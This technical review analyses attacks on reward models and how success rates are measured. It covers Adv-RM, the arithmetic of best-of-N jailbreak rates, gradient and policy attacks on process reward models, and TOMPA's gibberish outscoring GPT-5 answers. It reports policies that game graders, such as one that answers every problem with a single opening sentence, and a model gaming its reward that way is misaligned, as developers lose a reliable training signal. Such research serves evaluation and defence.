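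These targets ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time, but newer models have since overtaken at least one of them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists the Skywork Gemma model at 75.8 on RewardBench 2 and an 8-billion-parameter successor at 84.1. The higher score is little evidence that the successor resists attacks better, since it scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*.

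### Errors that both reward models share

The second reward model limits which exploits Adv-RM can find. Suppose each model's score is the true quality $q$, plus an error $c$ that both models make, plus an error of its own, $u_1$ or $u_2$. With a weight of 10 on the second model, a response that clears the threshold earns the attacker

$$R_1-10R_2=-9(q+c)+u_1-10u_2.$$

Quality and shared error enter the attacker's reward only as a sum. A response that both models overrate by three points lowers that reward by 27 points, as does a response that is actually three points better. Training therefore discourages exploits that fool both models. These may be the most serious ones, because a developer who compares several reward models won't notice them either.

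Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved a general version of this limit. If a response's true quality is higher by some amount and every judge's error is lower by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. Comparing the judges' scores therefore cannot distinguish a good response from one they all overrate, however many judges there are. Distinguishing them requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption about the errors.

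*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) combined several reward models and still found exploits that worked on the whole group, because its members made similar mistakes. Groups whose members differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning generalized less well than groups whose members were pretrained separately. The two reward models in Adv-RM's simulated test differ only by seed, so they probably share many errors that the attacker had no incentive to find.

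Bukharin and colleagues list this dependence among their method's limitations. It does little to undermine their high success rates, because the gold model or an outside judge determines what counts as a success, and the second model only guides the search. The dependence matters more when Adv-RM finds no attacks.

### What retraining removes

The reward models that withstood the attack after two rounds of retraining had 8 billion parameters. Bukharin and colleagues had trained them on human preference data, adding the attacker's responses as examples of poor answers. DeepSeek-R1 was the judge. The team did not retrain the three public reward models this way, so it is unknown whether the same repair would work on Nemotron 340B.

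Training a new attacker against the retrained model is a harder test than replaying the old attacks. But the new attacker comes from the same method, is trained with the same kind of reward, and still misses errors that both reward models share. Its failure shows that Adv-RM can no longer find exploits in that reward model, but exploits that need another kind of search could all remain.

The paper's figures suggest that the attacks cover a narrow range. When Bukharin and colleagues later trained policies, about 1,000 adversarial examples gave the best results, and adding more made the policies worse. They suggest that the examples were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* adds that Adv-RM's attacker writes natural language and so can't reach arbitrary strings of tokens. This slightly overstates the restriction, since Adv-RM found gibberish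 in long responses to Llama-Nemotron 70B, but its search does start from fluent text because it begins with a chat model.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, note that Bukharin and colleagues did not test the retrained models against standard attacks. Their own experiments give some idea of what such tests might have shown. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models against one kind of attack, then tried several others on them, editing a rejected response until it outscored the chosen one or reached the limit of 512 steps.

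One of these attacks, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. Training against it cut its success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%. The same training lowered the success rate of another attack, which uses a language model to propose swaps that fit the context, from 99.3% to 97.0%, and raised the average number of steps it needed from 49 to 76. Training against inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 2.33% to 0.03%, but HotFlip still succeeded 92.0% of the time. Training against one attack therefore gave some protection against others, but far less than a test with the original attack would suggest.

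Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested retraining against an ordinary policy in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They cite Adv-RM among proposals for making reward models robust through better training. Their policy wrote replies for a clinical counsellor, and their reward model learned from psychologists' preferences. Training against this reward model alone made the policy repetitive. For example, the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

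Baldo and colleagues collected 20 such habits and built about 15,000 preference pairs in which the rejected response showed at least one of them. They added these pairs to the original training set of roughly 30,000 samples. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.61% against 78.48%), and a new policy exploited it again. The policy's proxy score kept climbing while its results on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell. Most of its habits were different from those in the first run.

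Baldo and colleagues' reward model had learned from thousands of examples of its own exploits, yet a policy could still easily find others. This doesn't refute the result for Adv-RM, because they retrained the model only once, on habits that emerged in ordinary training, and many of those habits are harmless in a single reply. A dedicated attacker might have supplied more useful examples.

The better evidence for Adv-RM's retraining comes from ordinary policy training, because it searches differently from the method that produced the retraining examples. Policies trained against the retrained reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. In the simulated setting, their best gold score was only slightly higher, so retraining mostly delayed or softened the decline. A simpler method called RRM, which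 adds responses taken from unrelated prompts and needs no attacker, also did well, though its training runs were less stable than Adv-RM's. Adv-RM used about three times as much compute as conventional training.

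## One try against 392 tries: how the aggregation rule changes the rate

Bukharin and colleagues gave one attacker four tries per prompt and another at least 50. Chouldechova and colleagues examined how much such differences can distort a comparison. Their examples come from jailbreak tests of chat models, but the arithmetic applies to any attack success rate. In their main example, one method scored 89% with 392 tries per prompt, and another scored 31% with one try per prompt.

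### Two conditions for comparing rates

Suppose a team tests a new attack and an old one on the same model and observes success rates of 65% and 40%. The new attack did better in that test, but calling it the better attack is a larger claim because it also covers prompts that nobody tried. For that claim, the observed rate is an estimate of the probability that the attack succeeds on a prompt drawn from the whole population of interest. Statisticians call this probability the estimand.

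Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two observed rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two population quantities makes sense. A one-try probability and an any-of-392 probability fail this condition, even with unlimited prompts and a perfect judge. The second, measurement validity, is that each observed rate accurately measures its own quantity. A confidence interval doesn't guarantee either condition, because it covers only the chance variation in a sample.

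Rates can meet the first condition but fail the second. One cause is a set of prompts that doesn't represent the intended population. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that an earlier evaluation had listed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found one prompt where complying would clearly have broken the rules, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. Another cause is a judge that makes more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's, so equally vulnerable systems get different rates. This may have happened in the Adv-RM tests, where Llama-Nemotron 70B looked far more robust than Nemotron 340B only when Llama 405B was the judge.

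### What 392 tries can do

The 89% and 31% come from a comparison that Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published in 2023, with Llama 2 13B Chat as the target. Their method drew eight responses to each prompt at each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. The rival method drew one response per prompt, which the judge evaluated directly.

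Let $p$ be the probability that one try succeeds on a given prompt. A single try fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent and $p$ stays the same, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $k=392$, the chance that every try fails is $0.99^{392}$, or about 2%. An attack that fails 99 times in 100 on every prompt therefore has a success rate of 1% under a one-try rule and about 98% under an any-of-392 rule.

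The formula assumes the scoring model picks a successful response whenever there is one. In a rerun by Chouldechova and colleagues, choosing responses with the scoring model gave only modestly lower rates than choosing them with the judge, so it is reasonable to treat the 89% as an any-of-392 rate.

Neither figure can be converted into the other's terms. An any-of-392 rate of 89% requires an average $p$ of only 0.6% if all prompts are equally vulnerable, but 89% if attacks on each prompt either always succeed or always fail. Likewise, the rival's 31% might stay at 31% with 392 tries or rise to almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that counts any success among 392 of the rival's candidate attacks for each prompt. The rival's search had produced 500 candidates per prompt, but the comparison used only the last.

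### Why the average success probability is not enough

The any-of-k rate for a set of prompts is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$ over those prompts, so it depends on how $p$ varies between them. For example, two invented sets of ten prompts both have an average $p$ of 0.2. In the even set, $p$ is 0.2 on every prompt. In the uneven set, $p$ is 0.96 on two prompts and 0.01 on the other eight.

| Tries per prompt | Even set | Uneven set |
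|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 28% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 52% |
| 392 | 100% | 98% |

In the uneven set, two prompts almost always succeed on the first try and gain little from more tries, while the other eight need hundreds of tries. For a given average $p$, the any-of-k rate is highest when all prompts have the same $p$, because $1-(1-p)^k$ rises more slowly as $p$ increases.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern when they drew 49 responses to each of 100 prompts at every sampling setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-try rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is), while the any-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures lowered $p$ on many prompts but also left fewer prompts with a $p$ of practically zero. The original paper concluded that some sampling settings make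 models more vulnerable, but for this model that is true mainly of the any-of-49 rate. The one-try rate rose more noticeably with temperature on the 7-billion-parameter version.

Estimating success over several tries from the average solve rate alone can produce a large error. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. Using each problem's own solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

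Uneven success can also reverse a ranking when more tries are allowed. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with two sets of problems, one with success probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 and the other with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first set has the higher one-try rate, 53% against 13%, but with 20 tries the second leads by 84% to 67%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed such a reversal when testing two jailbreak methods against GPT-4.1-mini. The method with the lower one-try rate was ahead at 15 tries.

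After many tries, the prompts that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a $p$ near zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that with enough of these prompts, the overall failure rate falls as a power of the number of tries, even though it falls exponentially on each prompt. Feng and colleagues modelled $p$ with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of prompts without a success after $N$ tries is then roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have a $p$ near zero. With $\alpha=0.4$, an attack that succeeds on half the prompts within 100 tries succeeds on 80% within 1,000. If every prompt had the same $p$, the attack would succeed on 99.9%. From 100 tries per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted any-of-1,000 rates with an average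 error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

### Resampling as a baseline

Extra tries raise the any-of-k rate by themselves, so an attack with $k$ tries should have to beat $k$ repetitions of the unmodified prompt. In a large evaluation, Chu and colleagues counted any success among about 50 tries for each of 17 jailbreak methods, but gave the unmodified prompts only one try, which succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 prompts to that model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, with no jailbreak method, the any-of-50 rate was 83%. In the evaluation by Chu and colleagues, the best of the 17 methods had scored 88% ± 4 points, and most had scored below 60%.

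The two evaluations used different judges, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little. The 83% may be too high, because some of the prompts were harmless and responses at such a high temperature can be incoherent. Judging errors also accumulate over tries, as real successes do. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of failures, independently each time, would record a false success on 39% of prompts within 50 tries. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found a related pattern in mathematics, where answers a checker accepted only after many failed attempts were more often wrong.

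A test at an ordinary temperature suggests that the resampling effect is real but smaller. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 0.8. With one try per request, no request succeeded under any of their three judging procedures. With 100 tries per request, the share that succeeded at least once was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model following detailed criteria. An informal reading of the responses gave the lowest estimate, about 42%.

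Nguyen and colleagues also compared two jailbreak methods under different limits on the number of responses. The first method had a success rate of 64% with its original limit of 25 responses per request, while the second had a rate of 32% with one response. When both were limited to five, the second method's rate was 66% and the first's was 16%. The new limit also reduced the first method's parallel searches from five to one, so the number of responses may explain only part of the reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing unmodified requests both with one try and with as many tries as the attack gets.

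For a reward model, the equivalent baseline is to draw $k$ responses per prompt from the policy before any attack training and count exploits under the same rules. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) applies a one-try version of this baseline to policies trained against language-model judges. It measures the share of 200 outputs that are wrong but accepted, and it counts a type of exploit as having emerged only when, at two consecutive checks, its share is at least five percentage points above its level before training.

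### Four success rates from the same responses

In tests of reward models, $p$ is the probability that one of the attacker's responses to a prompt is an exploit. Suppose an attacker writes four responses to each of four prompts. On prompt A, all four are exploits. On prompt B, one is an exploit, but a good response has a higher proxy score. On prompt C, one is an exploit and has the highest proxy score of the four. On prompt D, none of the responses is an exploit.

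| Aggregation rule | Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all responses | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | How much of the attacker's output consists of exploits? |
| Any of the four | 3 of 4 (75%) | On how many prompts can this attacker produce an exploit at all? |
| The response with the highest proxy score | 2 of 4 (50%) | How often would best-of-four sampling return an exploit? |
| All four | 1 of 4 (25%) | On how many prompts does the attack work every time? |

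The per-response rate matters most for policy training, because every sampled response receives a reward and each exploit pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The any-of-four rate suits an audit, which looks for any weakness. Computing this rate requires measuring the gold quality of each response with a high proxy score. Selecting the response with the lowest gold quality among those that clear the proxy threshold gives the same rate, because that response is an exploit whenever any of the four is.

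A developer who uses best-of-N sampling sees only proxy scores, so the relevant rate is the one for the response with the highest proxy score. Bukharin and colleagues instead chose among Adv-RM's four responses by how much two reward models disagreed, so their rate need not match any of the four in the table. Under the all-of-k rule, which *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses for jailbreaks, the expected rate is the average of $p^k$ across prompts. Uneven prompts raise this rate instead of lowering it. With two tries, it is 4% for the even set above and 18% for the uneven one.

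More tries can never lower the any-of-k rate, but they can move the proxy-chosen rate in either direction. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed the use of reward-model scores to choose between right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and right answers score one point higher on average, but wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 against 1.0 for right answers. By their approximation, the highest-scoring wrong answer matches the highest-scoring right one at about 23 samples. With enough samples beyond that, the highest-scoring answer is almost always wrong. A test with four samples would make this reward model look safer than it is for a developer who draws 1,000.

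Experiments on choosing right answers show that the any-of-k rate can be much higher than the rate for the chosen response. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model answered 512 grade-school mathematics questions 32 times each. It produced at least one right answer on 77.2% of the questions, and a perfect checker picked a right answer on every one of those. When 10% of the checker's verdicts were flipped at random, the share of questions with a right answer chosen fell to 53.1%. When half were flipped, it fell to 21.1%, no better than picking without a checker.

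Testers who try several attacks on each prompt must also choose whether to report the success rate of the single best attack or the share of prompts on which any attack works. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 variants of one jailbreak on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The average variant succeeded on 16% of prompts and the best on 81%, but every prompt had at least one variant that worked. Testers face the same choice when they run a list of known exploits against a reward model.

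Readers can rarely convert one of these rates into another unless the researchers logged every attempt. With $n$ logged attempts on a prompt, of which $c$ succeeded, an unbiased estimate of the any-of-k rate for any $k$ up to $n$ is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one of eight logged responses is an exploit, the estimated success rate over four tries is 50%, because a random four of the eight include the exploit half the time. Putting $p=1/8$ into the earlier formula gives 41%. This shortcut underestimates on average because it treats a noisy estimate of $p$ as exact.

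## Reward Under Attack: three attackers give one step-by-step grader three different verdicts

Changing the attacker can alter a verdict as much as changing the number of tries. Tiwari and colleagues attacked process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, in three ways: editing existing solutions, optimizing token strings with gradients, and training a policy on the score. The gradient attack failed against a 7-billion-parameter grader from Alibaba's Qwen team. The trained policy got a perfect score from the same grader but solved none of the problems.

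### From step scores to one score

A process reward model reads a solution from left to right and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Attacks and policy training need a single number, so researchers must choose a rule for combining the step scores. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score for the Qwen grader. For two Skywork graders, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, they used the last step's score.

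They used two rules because the graders' scores measure different things. Some graders learn to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the last prediction already takes the whole solution into account, so it can serve as the solution's score. Other graders, including Qwen's, learn to judge whether each step is correct. For them the minimum or the product works better, because one wrong step invalidates a solution. Skywork averages all the step scores when it ranks answers, so the last-step rule was Tiwari and colleagues' choice, and it makes one kind of attack easier.

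Suppose a four-step solution has an error in step 3, and the grader scores the steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. An attacker could add a fluent closing step that scores 0.95, or delete everything after the first step.

| Rule | Original | Closing step added | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The grader reads from left to right, so later text doesn't change earlier scores. Under the minimum rule, which scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, adding steps at the end can never raise the score, and deleting steps from the end can never lower it. This makes the rule hard to beat for an attacker who can only add text at the end, but easy for one who can stop early.

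### Edits that keep or break the logic

For the edits, Tiwari and colleagues started from ProcessBench, a public set of mathematical solutions in which annotators marked the first wrong step. A language model rewrote the solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four kinds of edit preserve the logic, so the score should not change, and the other four should lower it. GPT-4o checked the edits, and the researchers read the cases where a score changed by more than 0.5. They released the result as a benchmark, PRM-BiasBench.

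In one example, Jeff walks 3 miles to work and back five times a week. The numerical edit changes the question to 8 miles and seven times but leaves the old numbers in the solution. The question swap pairs the same solution with a question about the length of a red rope.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
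| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers changed in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording a solution hardly changes the score from either Qwen or Skywork. Wrong numbers and invented assumptions lower Qwen's scores far more than Skywork's, so a tester who ran only these checks would choose Qwen. Qwen also does better on ProcessBench, an ordinary accuracy test that combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions into one figure. Zhang and colleagues report 73.5 for Qwen, 42.1 for Skywork 7B and 36.4 for Skywork 1.5B.

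Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency more than they verify reasoning. Their averages support this better for Skywork than for Qwen. They write in one caption that Qwen misses the invented assumptions, but these lower its score by 0.78 on average, nearly as much as wrong numbers do. Qwen's weakness in this test is its low sensitivity to the question. Removing the question lowers the average score by only 0.07, so text that would suit any question could still score well.

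Tiwari and colleagues presented an earlier version of the study in 2025. It used only these edits and found the graders generally robust to superficial changes, but that finding covers only the edits tested. Rewording a sentence mostly leaves its formatting unchanged. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2026) analysed features inside the Qwen grader that are active during reasoning and found that 80% of them respond to formatting such as whitespace and punctuation.

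### Strings found with gradients

For the gradient attack, Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. They looked for one string of 1, 50 or 100 tokens that would raise the average score when added to all eight. Gradients can't act directly on a choice between tokens, so the search gives each position $i$ in the string a probability $p_{i,v}$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and adjusts those probabilities. Nobody can type a blend of tokens, so the search also penalizes the entropy

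$$\Omega=-\sum_i\sum_v p_{i,v}\ln p_{i,v},$$

which is zero only when every position has settled on a single token. The weight of this penalty grows a thousandfold over 1,000 rounds. The researchers then added the finished string to eight solutions from the 2025 competition, which had played no part in the search. The average scores on those eight were:

| Tokens added | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
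|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 0.320 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.261 | 0.309 |
| 50 | 0.529 | 0.389 | 0.282 |
| 100 | 0.924 | 0.377 | 0.245 |

A string made mostly of formatting tokens and connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus" tripled the score from Skywork 1.5B. The larger Skywork grader's score changed by at most 0.07. Qwen's average score fell by 0.042 with 100 tokens.

These results are weak evidence that Qwen is robust, because the search for strings that raise its scores went badly. On the 2024 solutions the search was supposed to improve, Qwen's average was 0.658 with no added tokens, and the best string reached only 0.437. A better search might still find strings that work.

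The comparison also varied the scoring rule and the string's position, not just the grader. For Skywork, the string went at the end of the solution, where the last-step rule takes its score. For Qwen, it went between the question and the solution, because text after the first wrong step couldn't have affected the minimum. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the minimum rule protects Qwen, since raising one step's score pushes others down. If so, the rule explains Qwen's resistance at least as much as the network does. The attack on the 1.5B grader might also have looked much weaker under Skywork's own averaging rule. If a solution has ten steps and the string changes only the last score, a rise of 0.62 in that score lifts the average by 0.06. Scoring a Skywork grader by its minimum, with the string in the same place as for Qwen, would help separate the rule's effect from the network's.

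### A policy that learned to write nothing

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on the 2024 AIME problems, with the grader's score as the only reward. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

With Skywork 1.5B as the grader, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the policy wrote elaborate, wrong solutions and accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen as the grader, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to 0%. By then the policy was answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

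That sentence contains no mistake, and no later steps follow it that could lower the minimum. The collapse also sustains itself, because once all the responses in a group are identical, none scores above the average and GRPO has nothing left to reinforce.

The gradient search could not have found this exploit because it could add tokens to a flawed solution but could not remove the flawed step. The policy had access only to the scores, not the weights, but it could write any output, including a nearly empty one. A developer who ranked the three graders by the gradient attack would have chosen Qwen as the most robust, and training with it would have failed within 100 steps.

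The experiment overturned the favourable verdict on Qwen, but it didn't show whether Qwen or Skywork is the better choice. Both policies learned almost no mathematics, and their accuracy differs by only about one problem. The scores of 1.0 and 0.8 aren't comparable either, because the two graders measure different things.

The policy was also too small to solve more than a few AIME problems before training, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and exploits were almost the only way to raise its score. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) used the same Qwen grader in a setting where accuracy had further to fall. The policy stopped putting its final answers in a box, the usual convention in these tests, and accuracy fell by 36.5 percentage points to 4.3%.

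A similar collapse had appeared a year earlier with another grader. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained policies that ended up writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. They attribute this to the grader reading left to right, which means it scores an opening step without information about whether anything follows. The usual method trains a policy to raise the sum of its step scores. Training it to raise the lowest step score instead delayed the collapse from about training step 25 to step 270 but did not prevent it.

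Some step graders resist exploitation for longer than others. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, built two graders from the same language model and the same solutions, but used human labels for each step in only one of them. The two graders picked the best of eight finished answers equally well, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%. When each served as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training on the labelled grader collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, while training on the unlabelled one ran to the end with no sign of exploitation. A more general 7-billion-parameter policy exploited both, giving empty replies to the labelled grader and stopping after one correct opening step with the other. The test on finished answers hadn't revealed the difference between the graders, presumably because few finished answers stop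 after the opening step.

One possible fix is to reward correct final answers as well. Cheng and colleagues got a stable run by adding exact answer checks on a tenth of the problems. With the Qwen grader, however, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* found that adding a reward for the final answer left accuracy at 4.0%. It isn't clear which difference between the two set-ups explains the different results.

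### How much of the gain was style

The policy trained on Skywork 1.5B still wrote full solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues could test what it had learned. They had it solve problems from the 2025 competition, rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics, and scored them again. If the policy had gained only through better reasoning, rephrasing should not have changed the scores.

Solutions to these problems scored 0.246 on average before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that 0.169 to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

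The 43% is better understood as the share of the gain that depends on wording. Attributing the rest to content is generous, given that accuracy stayed near zero throughout training. Rephrasing can leave other features in place, such as the number of steps or the kind of claims a solution makes, and the policy may have learned to exploit those as well. Nearly all of the gain could therefore come from exploiting the grader.

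Rephrasing may lower the score of any solution, which would create a smaller error in the other direction. In the edit test, it lowered Skywork 7B's scores by an average of 0.02. Subtracting that leaves 0.149, or 38% of the gain. This correction is rough because it comes from a larger grader and different solutions. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions would provide a proper control.

### What an average over eight solutions can show

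For the gradient attack, Tiwari and colleagues report average scores, but a success rate needs a threshold. Suppose a flawed solution counts as an exploit if it scores above 0.5. Since no score can exceed 1, the average over eight solutions constrains how many score above 0.5.

| Grader and string, 2025 solutions | Average score | Solutions that could be above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, no string | 0.305 | 0 to 4 |
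| Skywork 1.5B, 50 tokens | 0.529 | 1 to 8 |
| Skywork 1.5B, 100 tokens | 0.924 | 7 or 8 |
| Qwen 7B, no string | 0.287 | 0 to 4 |
| Qwen 7B, 100 tokens | 0.245 | 0 to 3 |

The main result against Skywork 1.5B still holds after this conversion, because the 100-token string must have succeeded on at least seven of the eight solutions. The result for 50 tokens is compatible with almost any success rate. For Qwen, the success rate could have risen while the average fell. For example, if all eight solutions scored 0.287 before the attack, none was an exploit. If three then scored 0.6 and the other five 0.032, the average would fall to 0.245 and the success rate would rise to 37.5%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it is consistent with the averages.

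The same arithmetic gives a noise floor for the 2024 solutions. Qwen's average on those eight flawed solutions was 0.658 with no string, so at least three of them must have scored above 0.5. A tester using this threshold would have reported a success rate of 37.5% or more without any attack.

Eight solutions are also too few to support fine distinctions. Without an attack, Qwen's average score differs by 0.371 between the 2024 and 2025 sets, about nine times the 0.042 change that is interpreted as resistance to the string. A drop of 0.34 in the score of a single solution would produce that 0.042 change. Even eight successes out of eight are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 63%.

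In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) edited a larger sample of 4,687 solutions in ways meant to leave the final answer and its correctness unchanged, and counted how often a grader's score rose by more than 10%. Inserting steps that merely restate or re-verify earlier ones raised the Qwen grader's score by more than 10% on 47.6% of solutions (±4.3 points). Tiwari and colleagues had found that extra words barely changed the same grader's scores, but their edits lengthened existing steps and did not add new ones. How much added steps can help again depends on how the step scores are combined. If the scores are averaged, added steps raise a solution's score whenever they score above the average of its existing steps.

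Under the 10% rule, a rise from 0.02 to 0.03 counts as inflation, but a solution that already scores above 0.91 can never count, because a 10% increase would take it past the maximum score of 1. The sample also mixes correct solutions with deliberately corrupted ones, so the 47.6% measures unearned increases in score. An exploit rate would be the share of wrong solutions that end up above a fixed score.

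## TOMPA: counting gibberish that outscores a strong reference answer

*Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack, or TOMPA, in which the attacker writes gibberish. Because the responses are gibberish, the method doesn't need judges to decide whether a high-scoring response is poor, as Bukharin and colleagues did, or solutions already known to be wrong, as Tiwari and colleagues did. The results below come from the revised version of the paper, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, unless the text mentions the first version.

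### Scrambling what the policy writes

Language models read and write tokens, which are numbered entries in a vocabulary, and model families number them differently. In ordinary training, software turns the policy's tokens into text and then splits that text into the reward model's tokens. TOMPA inserts a fixed substitution between the two models. If the substitution turns "dog" into "Concat", the reward model reads "Concat" whenever the policy writes "dog", and receives a coherent story about a dog as nonsense.

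Zhang and colleagues tried two substitutions. Identity token mapping keeps each token's number but looks it up in the reward model's vocabulary, so the policy and reward model must come from different families. Random permutation shuffles the vocabulary once and uses that shuffle throughout training.

The rest is ordinary GRPO training on the scores of the scrambled responses, with eight responses per prompt. The attacker sees only the scores, not the reward model's weights or gradients. The scrambling matters because training can reinforce only what a policy samples, and a chat model rarely samples gibberish. Scrambling turns the model's normal variation in phrasing into varied gibberish that training can reinforce.

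This takes many queries. The first version describes ten passes without a KL penalty over 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, or about 800,000 scored responses.

### A reference answer in place of a gold score

Let $R$ be the reward model's score, $y_a$ the scrambled response to prompt $x$, and $y_{\text{ref}}$ GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The attack succeeds if

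$$R(x,y_a)>R(x,y_{\text{ref}}).$$

Adv-RM's standard rule also required the attacker's response to be worse than the one it outscores. Zhang and colleagues assume this requirement is met. One of their prompts is a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack's response repeats programming names such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. This response scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

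Dropping the gold score removes the judge's errors, which greatly affected Adv-RM's results. The rule uses only the order of the raw scores, so they don't need a common scale. The standard is also fairly hard to meet, because the reference comes from a strong model.

The assumption that the text is worthless seems safe here. The evidence is only a handful of printed examples, but the substitution makes it very unlikely that a scrambled response would answer the prompt by accident. The same rule would not work for a readable attack, because an honest answer that the reward model preferred to GPT-5's would count as a success even if it was better.

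The success rule also assumes, less obviously, that GPT-5's score is equally hard to beat under every reward model. Suppose two reward models both score a piece of gibberish above 60% of ordinary responses, but the first scores GPT-5's answer above 90% of them and the second scores it above only 40%. The attack fails against the first and succeeds against the second, even though the gibberish ranks equally high under both. Anyone comparing reward models by this rule should therefore also report how the reference answers rank among ordinary responses.

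### Results and random-text controls

The targets were two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and its Qwen3 counterpart, which ranked first and sixth on RewardBench 2. The test used 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, which covers facts, creative writing, opinions and requests for something random. Each attack produced eight responses per prompt, or 800 in total.

| Reward model | Responses | Mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
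|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based | GPT-5 references | 17.48 | – |
| | Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| | Permutation, before training | −18.15 | 1.125% |
| | Identity mapping, trained | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| | Permutation, trained | 43.78 | 100% |
| Qwen-based | GPT-5 references | 8.12 | – |
| | Random tokens | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| | Identity mapping, trained | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| | Permutation, trained | 14.81 | 92.9% |

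The random tokens and the untrained permutation show how often gibberish passes this rule by chance. They rule out the explanation that these reward models give high scores to any strange text. The models score such text low on average, and the untrained permutation beat the reference only nine times in 800.

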